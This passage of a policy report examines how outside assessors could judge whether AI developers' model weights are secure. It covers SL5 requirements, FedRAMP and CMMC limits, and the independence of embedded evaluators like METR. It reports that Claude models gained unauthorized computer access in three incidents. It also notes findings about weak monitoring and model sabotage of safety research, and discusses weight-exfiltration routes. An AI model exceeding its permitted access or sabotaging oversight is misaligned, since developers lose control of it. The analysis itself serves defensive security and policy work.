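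*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level, SL5, into draft requirements. The SL5 Task Force, which wrote it, worked with security staff from AI developers and wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The requirements are meant to prevent sabotage as well as theft. The draft is only version 0.1, and covers measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

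### One claim, taken apart

If a developer claims that a state-backed insider could not copy its weights, it is making a claim about SL4 at least, because a foreign intelligence service that bribes or blackmails an employee can add its own hackers, equipment and money. A disgruntled employee acting alone is an SL3 problem. A testable version of the claim would be: "An engineer with legitimate access, helped by 100 specialists with $10 million and a year to prepare, would probably fail to copy the full weights from any place where we keep them."

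The first difficulty is with the words "any place." A FedRAMP boundary surrounds the service that agencies use, and a CMMC assessment covers the systems that handle CUI and the ones that protect them. A developer's own weights would not normally be CUI. Copies also sit on the training cluster (thousands of specialized chips working together), in checkpoints saved during training, and on the servers for commercial customers, all of which may lie outside the boundary. A thief needs only one copy, and RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among its 38 methods of attack. An assessor could correctly pass the government service while the same weights were easy to steal from a research machine.

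The next table assumes that the weights are inside the boundary. If they are outside it, neither kind of assessor would test anything in the table.

| Part of the claim | FedRAMP assessor | C3PAO | What neither program requires them to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the weights | Tests accounts, permissions and logins | Same | Whether one authorized person could make a copy alone |
| What can leave the cluster | Tests firewalls and approved connections | Same | How long a full copy would take by each route |
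| Hardware and physical access | Tests site controls, or relies on the data center's own approval | Tests locks, visitor rules and similar controls | Radio leakage and attacks on the chips |
| Staff vetting | Checks that screening took place | Same | Whether screening would expose a foreign agent |
| Detection | Tests logs and alerts, with simulated attacks for some services | Tests logs and alerts | Whether staff would stop a weight theft in time |
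| The developer's AI agents | Tests their accounts and permissions | Same | What they would do if someone tricked them |

**Access.** Either assessor would check who has an account, who approved it and whether former employees still have one. The engineer in the example would pass all of these checks. A better safeguard is to ensure that no one person can copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires two people to authorize sensitive operations on the weights, and bans interactive coding on the machines that hold them, so that only tested and signed programs can run there. A FedRAMP assessor could easily verify a two-person rule that the developer had documented. Finding a maintenance tool that lets an administrator bypass the rule would take more skill.

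The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a defender can slow their theft by limiting the connection. Copying two terabytes takes about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second, but 185 days at one megabit per second. The SL5 draft would therefore put a physical limit on the outbound connection from the machines that hold the weights. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, also mentions limiting the rate of traffic at some high-security data centers.

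To verify this part of the claim, the assessor would have to measure every route by which data can leave, including backups and removable drives. The SL5 draft creates one such route by requiring developers to use encrypted physical media for any transfer above the limit. Checking the firewall would not be enough, because an insider could send the weights over an approved connection. An attacker can also imitate a model without copying its weights, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. RAND counts this as model theft, and a limit set to stop terabytes from leaving would do little to prevent it.

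**Hardware.** Assessors of a cloud service often don't inspect the building, because the service runs in another company's data center and relies on that company's FedRAMP approval. When they do, they look for ordinary precautions such as locks and visitor records. A state might instead pick up the faint radio signals that computers give off, or plant a device such as the $180 USB cable RAND cites, which gives an attacker full remote control of a machine.

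It might also attack the small controllers that administrators use to manage each server remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a break-in at this management layer could spread across an entire cluster. The developer cannot fix some weaknesses. Thiergart and colleagues point out that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

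FedRAMP and CMMC assessors can check that a developer screened its staff, but they can't tell from a completed background check whether a foreign intelligence service later recruited an employee. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough for SL5 without the government's help. Their draft partly makes up for this by requiring two authorized people to be present wherever someone could reach the model weights.

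FedRAMP's red team exercises come closest to a real test of whether a company can detect an attack. Under CMMC, a C3PAO would check that the company keeps and reviews its logs but would not attack anything. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, monitoring tools that work in an office network may not handle the volume of traffic inside an AI cluster. Operators may also hesitate to stop a training run to investigate an alert, since idle chips are expensive.

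An assessor could test this directly by trying to send out two terabytes of random data disguised as weights and timing how long the developer took to cut the connection. If the copy would finish in 27 minutes, an alert that someone reads the next morning comes too late to stop it. The result would go out of date quickly, though. Guo and Tomlinson note that traditional audits are snapshots, while AI data centers change all the time.

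**AI agents.** Developers increasingly let AI systems write code and run experiments, and Guo and Tomlinson classify these agents as potential insiders. Assessors can check an agent's permissions as they would any other account's, but the agent may find a way to do something its developer did not intend to permit. On July 30, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

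Unauthorized access to a computer falls far short of stealing weights, but the incidents are a good reason not to treat a list of permissions as proof of what an agent can reach. Agents can also leak information without breaking into anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a coding assistant with broad access might show an employee research that the employee isn't allowed to see. Even the SL5 draft has no measures specific to misbehaving models, though many of its defenses against spies would also restrict such models.

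### The skills the task needs

FedRAMP and CMMC both require assessors to have general security credentials and experience, but neither requires experience with AI clusters or with the methods of intelligence agencies.

An SL4 attacker may also spend 27 times what one cloud provider told GAO it had paid its FedRAMP assessor. An assessor doesn't need to match that spending, because the developer can supply in a day the diagrams and accounts that a spy might take months to obtain (unless it withholds them, as Microsoft was accused of doing). But the assessor must know what such an attacker would try.

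For SL4 and SL5, that knowledge is scarce. RAND found that even some senior security experts had not heard of certain state attack methods or assumed they were impossible. The experts it consulted mostly agreed on what weaker attackers could do but disagreed much more about what states could do, especially with attacks that exploit physical side effects such as radio signals. Many of the national security experts said that most of the state operations they knew about had never become public.

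This makes it hard to check an assessor's competence at these levels. BCR Cyber, which has FedRAMP candidates look for planted faults, could build a similar exercise around a simulated AI cluster, with an unprotected checkpoint and a management network that too many people can reach. That would be a good test of whether a team understands AI infrastructure. But it couldn't include faults that only an intelligence agency knows how to exploit, because nobody outside one could plant them. At SL5, two capable firms might therefore honestly disagree, with no way to find out which was right.

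Assessors also lack a standard designed for AI training, so an accreditation body can't certify that a firm is competent to apply one. The Foundation for American Innovation reviewed the most widely used security standards, including the ones behind FedRAMP and CMMC, and found that they were not designed for AI training. Developers therefore have to treat their clusters like ordinary data centers or invent their own controls. Guo and Tomlinson's draft is a start, but it covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, staff and supply chain to other work. RAND has lists of measures for each level, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who wrote them, warn that they are not a complete standard.

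### What FedRAMP has assessed at AI developers

FedRAMP has reviewed AI developers' products to protect the agencies that use them. When FedRAMP (2025) began to prioritize AI services in August 2025, it asked for features such as central login and control over users' permissions. Services also had to guarantee that information a model learned from a customer's data would not leave the customer's environment without permission. The criteria did not mention protecting the developer's weights, which is reasonable for a program about federal data, since a thief could copy a model without seeing any agency's files.

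OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform, which lets other software use OpenAI's models, had gained Moderate-level approval through the newer 20x process. FedRAMP lists the offering in Class C, under a 20x pilot.

The approved products are separate versions of OpenAI's commercial products. They have fewer features, and government customers must send all API requests to a dedicated address, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. This separation is sensible for protecting agencies, but it means that approval of the government version is not evidence about the commercial one, let alone the research systems. OpenAI's announcement does not mention training clusters or weights, or name the assessment firm. Agencies can see the exact scope and supporting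 evidence in OpenAI's online portal.

According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, the company instead runs Claude for government inside a FedRAMP High environment belonging to Palantir, a software company with many government customers. FedRAMP's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service* shows that this environment has been certified in the highest class since November 2024. According to Palantir's description on AWS Marketplace, it sells space in the environment to other software companies, which inherit its security controls and can win approval in months or even weeks instead of years.

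Anthropic has a product with High approval, but much of the assessment behind it concerned Palantir's platform. Agencies can also use Claude through approved Amazon and Google services. As of late 2026, Anthropic's own API and its main business product, Claude Enterprise, had no FedRAMP approval, although Anthropic was seeking Moderate approval for Claude Enterprise. The company explains that FedRAMP certifies cloud services and that its models are "software components", which customers run inside a certified service. It does not name an assessment firm on the page where it explains this either.

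Anthropic also has something closer to a CMMC assessment. An outside firm has attested that Claude Enterprise complies with revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171, a newer edition than the one CMMC uses. Customers must sign a confidentiality agreement to read the attestation letter, and Anthropic says the letter is not a CMMC certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has a table of which products its other security audits cover. Because those audits are scoped product by product, they have the same limitation as a FedRAMP boundary.

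These records show that AI developers can work with assessment firms and complete the assessment process, but none of the records is a public judgment on whether anyone could steal the developers' model weights.

### The case for using these firms

The firms can still help a lot, because state agencies use simple methods when those work. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated several methods as feasible for every category of attacker, including amateurs. These included exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and gullible employees, and they work mainly because the defender has been careless. FedRAMP assessors and C3PAOs routinely look for this sort of carelessness. Of the 38 methods in RAND's original report, only eight were feasible for states but probably out of reach for the three weaker categories of attacker.

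Many of the existing controls would also apply to an AI developer. The Foundation for American Innovation calls many of the current controls "foundational" and recommends adding to them instead of starting again. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as a supplement to NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of controls behind FedRAMP's Rev5 requirements, and expect SL5 to need most of the controls in today's strictest government baselines. A FedRAMP assessor would already know how to test a large part of SL5.

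The firms also have habits that a group of skilled hackers might lack. They plan their tests in advance, keep evidence so that others can check it, and examine dull requirements as well as interesting ones. They are also used to handling confidential plans of clients' systems. This matters to an AI developer because attackers would want a full account of how to steal its weights.

These assessors could be most useful at the security levels where developers are now. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the leader of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most leading developers had roughly finished SL2 and were working toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. This is one person's estimate, and developers don't publish their levels. If it is about right, a good conventional assessor could probably find a developer's most urgent weaknesses, as long as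 the assessment covers every copy of the weights.

For SL3, such a firm would need to add people who understand AI clusters and run realistic tests of what an insider could do, such as the dummy theft of two terabytes. Those skills are available on the private market. For SL4 and SL5, it would also need people who know how states attack, and probably help from a government willing to share what it knows. Neither a developer nor anyone else relying on the report could tell from a firm's FedRAMP or CMMC credentials whether it had those skills or that help.

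## What would make an outside assessor of an AI developer independent?

A competent assessor could still mislead readers if the developer chose it, paid it, limited what it saw and edited what it published. The developer's influence over an assessment depends mainly on who selects the assessor, who pays, what access the assessor is guaranteed, who receives the full report, and who checks the assessor's work. Government rules settle most of these questions in FedRAMP and CMMC, while AI developers are settling them by contract with each assessor.

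### How AI developers arrange outside assessment

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. Those testers see a nearly finished model but little of the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to also admitting "embedded" evaluators, who work inside it with roughly an employee's access. They can watch a model develop in training, talk to staff and report incidents, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

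On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR internal access. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) described the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR employees have company computers and desks, and can use internal tools about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They work under an enforceable contract and separately from METR's other staff. Anthropic withholds customer data and legally privileged material, and shares details of its models' architecture only if someone at the company specifically approves.

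METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls into them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified and how much access it received. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. At the lowest of its three tiers, Anthropic chooses what the evaluator sees and must approve anything it publishes.

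OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

AI developers are also starting to promise the government that they will use outside assessors. In September, companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the auditors will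 start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against. CMMC similarly let firms issue certificates before the firms were accredited. Unless the January standards also define independence, each company can decide what counts as an outside auditor.

Most of the assessment work so far concerns how AI models behave, not whether someone could steal them. Accenture, a consulting company, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (whether they act as people intend). SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, reviews Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons. METR's *Updates* describes the closest thing to a security assessment, a three-week exercise in which one METR employee attacked some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise provides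 useful evidence about what a misbehaving agent could do, but it does not cover other threats, such as a spy who bribes an engineer. A developer that wants an assessor to judge whether its weights could be stolen would have to ask for that explicitly.

The next table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the two government programs.

| Choice | FedRAMP | CMMC Level 2 | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
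| Who selects the assessor | The cloud provider | The contractor | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The cloud provider | The contractor | METR's own funders |
| What access the assessor has | What the provider supplies | What the contractor supplies | Similar to an employee's, with exceptions |
| Who receives the findings | The provider, which passes them to the government | The contractor and the Defense Department | Anthropic, and the public after redactions |
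| Who checks the assessor | A2LA and FedRAMP | The Cyber AB and DIBCAC | No accreditation body |

### Who selects the assessor?

A cloud provider or defense contractor can replace a strict assessor with a more lenient one. The Gujarat trial suggests that this freedom can affect the findings even when every firm is qualified. AI developers have even more freedom because they don't have to choose from a list of accredited firms. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), experts think that developers' power to choose their reviewers threatens independence.

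Accenture shows what can go wrong when a developer chooses its own assessor. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also makes money by helping other companies adopt AI. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore embarrass Accenture in front of its own customers, even if Anthropic took the criticism well.

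METR has fewer commercial ties to Anthropic but closer personal ones. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

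METR's published work makes the strongest version of this criticism hard to accept. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It agreed, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. An assessor trying to please the developer is unlikely to have written that. Still, nobody knows what a reviewer without those friendships would have found. Barring people with close ties to a developer from assessing it would deal with much of the problem without excluding a whole organization from a field that has few.

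A more thorough remedy is for an outside body to assign the assessor. It could keep a list of qualified firms and draw one at random for each developer. The developer could object for a stated reason, such as the firm's investment in a competitor, but could not dismiss the firm during a term of several years. Anthropic's published conditions for a good evaluator are expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. They leave the choice of evaluator with the developer.

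There are serious objections to giving the government this job. The government buys AI products and wants American developers to succeed, so it has its own reasons to prefer a favorable report. Agencies' reliance on GCC High similarly influenced FedRAMP's decision to approve it. Officials might also send a hostile assessor to a company they dislike. Choosing assessors at random would prevent this in individual cases, but officials could still manipulate the list of candidates.

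Developers also worry, with good reason, about giving a firm they did not choose access to their most valuable secrets. They might cooperate with it only as far as the contract required. An independent board with members from government, industry and outside research could run the draw instead, provided developers could not outvote the other members.

### Who pays?

FedRAMP and CMMC assessors depend on fees from the companies they assess. Factory auditors paid this way reported somewhat fewer violations. METR avoids this dependence by refusing payment for its assessments. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies meter model use. METR can afford to refuse payment because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026.

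That money protects METR from losing a fee, but METR can still lose its access. An assessor whose reputation and research depend on inside access to Anthropic has something to lose from a harsh report, even if Anthropic pays it nothing. In the incentive model, V would then be the value of future access. A fixed term that the developer could not end early would protect METR more than any change in its funding.

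Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Anthropic's definition of an independent evaluator requires that it hold no equity in the company it evaluates and not depend on that company financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees are probably a small part of its income, so it could meet the financial requirement. But the people who run the Anthropic project may depend on it for their jobs. The definition also does not clearly cover an evaluator that sells services built on the developer's products.

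Anthropic acknowledges that this is not how funding should work in the long run. It would prefer a fund with several contributors or government money, but neither exists yet. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, so the temporary arrangement could become well established before anyone replaces it.

A pooled fund would have to be compulsory. If six developers contributed equally and voluntarily, one that disliked a report could leave and take a sixth of the budget with it. A levy would remove that threat, but it would do little good if developers still chose their own assessors.

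Funding the assessor from general taxes has other drawbacks. Taxpayers would pay to check some of the world's richest companies. Legislators could cut the budget after an unwelcome report or neglect it, and public agencies would struggle to match the salaries AI companies offer the same experts. The assessor would also depend on the government, which matters if the government wants a model released quickly. A levy set by law and paid to an independent body would avoid the cost to taxpayers and some of the political pressure, although legislators could still change the law.

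Anthropic plans to publish its own proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### What access can the assessor count on?

Embedded evaluators have much better access to information than the assessors of GCC High, who reportedly could not get what they needed from Microsoft. A METR employee embedded at Anthropic can look up how a system works on the company's internal network or ask the engineer who built it. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as openly as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

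Outside reviewers can also do good work using only documents if the developer cooperates. For a review of Anthropic's February risk report, SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of additional material. Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to 春夏冬. But the review depended on Anthropic's goodwill, and assessors most need guaranteed access when a company would prefer not to answer.

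An employee's access might also be too little to judge whether someone could steal the weights, because a careful developer keeps most employees away from the machines that store the weights. The assessor would need a complete list of copies of the weights, maps of the network, records of who can log in, and permission to attack the system without warning the staff who defend it. Little of this falls within the categories that Anthropic withholds, but the contract would have to list it explicitly.

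An assessor's independence also depends on being able to talk to employees privately. In the Accenture indictment, prosecutors allege that employees knew about security gaps that a manager was hiding from assessors. Reuters reported that AI companies and evaluators had discussed having company employees observe embedded teams to prevent leaks. An engineer would probably be less willing to mention a concealed weakness with a company observer in the room.

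A contract can require the assessor to publish a list of what it requested and did not receive, though no contract can force a developer to produce a diagram it doesn't have. METR's right to describe its access comes close to such a requirement. A list like this from Coalfire could have warned agencies about GCC High in 2020.

### Who receives the full report?

FedRAMP and CMMC both give the government more information from assessments than the public sees. Under assessors' contracts with AI companies, the main outside reader is the public, and the developer can remove evidence before publication.

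Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Reuters found that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

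In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the predefined categories it had announced three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

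METR was still free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a clear improvement on the private warnings that FedRAMP reportedly received about GCC High, because readers of METR's report at least know that evidence is missing. They still have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

Redactions can also make a company look better than it is. In its October review, METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had removed from its risk report. The unpublished material included examples of worrying model behavior and of how the monitoring systems had responded. After reading it, METR judged that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were more likely to cause harm.

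*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a smaller example. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In its private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the estimate, but it hid how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was.

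Full publication would be a mistake for a security assessment. A detailed report on how someone could steal a model's weights would be a gift to a foreign intelligence service, especially before the developer fixed the problems. A better arrangement would separate the readers:

- The public would learn what the assessor examined and when, which attackers the developer could probably stop, and what evidence the developer refused to provide.
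- A government office with the right expertise would receive the complete report directly from the assessor, so the developer could not edit it on the way.
- The developer's board would receive it too, because managers may play down problems they are responsible for.

Each extra copy of the report is something an attacker could steal, so officials might have to read it on the developer's premises. Delays to publication also need a limit, because a developer that could extend them indefinitely would in effect have a veto. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and an assessor could hold back technical details for longer if the repair needed new hardware.

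### Who checks the assessor?

Accreditation in FedRAMP and CMMC is a limited check, and the Pentagon's Inspector General found that the Cyber AB did parts of it poorly. Evaluators of AI developers don't even have an accreditation body to check their qualifications.

An assessor may hold several developers' secrets, so its own security needs checking too. DIBCAC inspects the computer systems of every C3PAO for this reason. METR (2026) voluntarily disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Anthropic and OpenAI could require an outside inspection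 of any evaluator's systems before letting it take confidential material away.

METR has also publicly judged other people's decisions. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic risk report and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and the reasons for them. Nobody reviews METR's own judgments this way. Another evaluator with equal access could, and Anthropic has said it eventually wants several evaluators at its highest tier, each publishing its own analysis.

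Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that two evaluators may be hard to compare if they use different methods, EconoTimes reported. She added that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. In a security assessment, that access would create another way to steal the weights, so a second team should work on the developer's own machines.

If two teams attack the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total (8 / 0.4). Together the teams found 14 different weaknesses, so about six remain. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find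 the easy ones. Even so, the estimate would give readers some idea of the assessors' accuracy, which FedRAMP and CMMC do not.

### Do these remedies work with only a few clients?

There are few leading AI developers, so each is worth a great deal to an assessor that depends on fees. Suppose an assessor has n clients that each bring in V, and would lose all of them if caught writing a lenient report. The penalty P is then n × V. Leniency is profitable if the chance of detection is below a break-even point, which was r × V / P in the earlier model and becomes r / n here.

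The next table uses the same invented values of r as before: 0.4 if the client can easily dismiss a strict assessor, and 0.05 if someone else assigns the assessor.

| Clients | Income lost with one client | Break-even chance if the client chooses | Break-even chance if somebody else assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 17% | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 40% | 5% |

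A firm with 200 clients has good reason to protect its reputation, even if a lenient report is unlikely to be detected. A firm with one or two clients has much less to protect, so it matters much more that someone other than the developer chooses the assessor. A large company such as Accenture has other business at stake, so it behaves more like the firm with 200 clients, as long as its other customers would care about a lenient report on an AI developer.

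The rules that AI companies want for protecting their secrets could make assessors more dependent on the developers they assess. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If it applied to whole evaluation firms, each could work for only one developer at a time. It would also prevent comparisons like those in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same month. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so both companies evidently accept some overlap. Using separate teams for different developers can limit leaks while leaving an evaluation firm less dependent on any one of them.

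Rotation is difficult for the same reason. If six developers each needed their own firm, and every firm had to sit out a full term before moving to a competitor, the market would need twelve firms. Anthropic and OpenAI have named six evaluators between them, most of which specialize in AI models rather than network security. Rotating the people in charge every few years would be more realistic than rotating firms. It would break up some friendships while keeping what the firm had learned about the developer's systems, though the firm would still want to keep the client.

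Checking the assessors is much cheaper with so few developers. DIBCAC could repeat only a small fraction of the assessments once planned for CMMC, but with six developers, a second team could recheck part of every assessment every year. Even an assessor with a single client would then have to expect someone to look for what it had left out.
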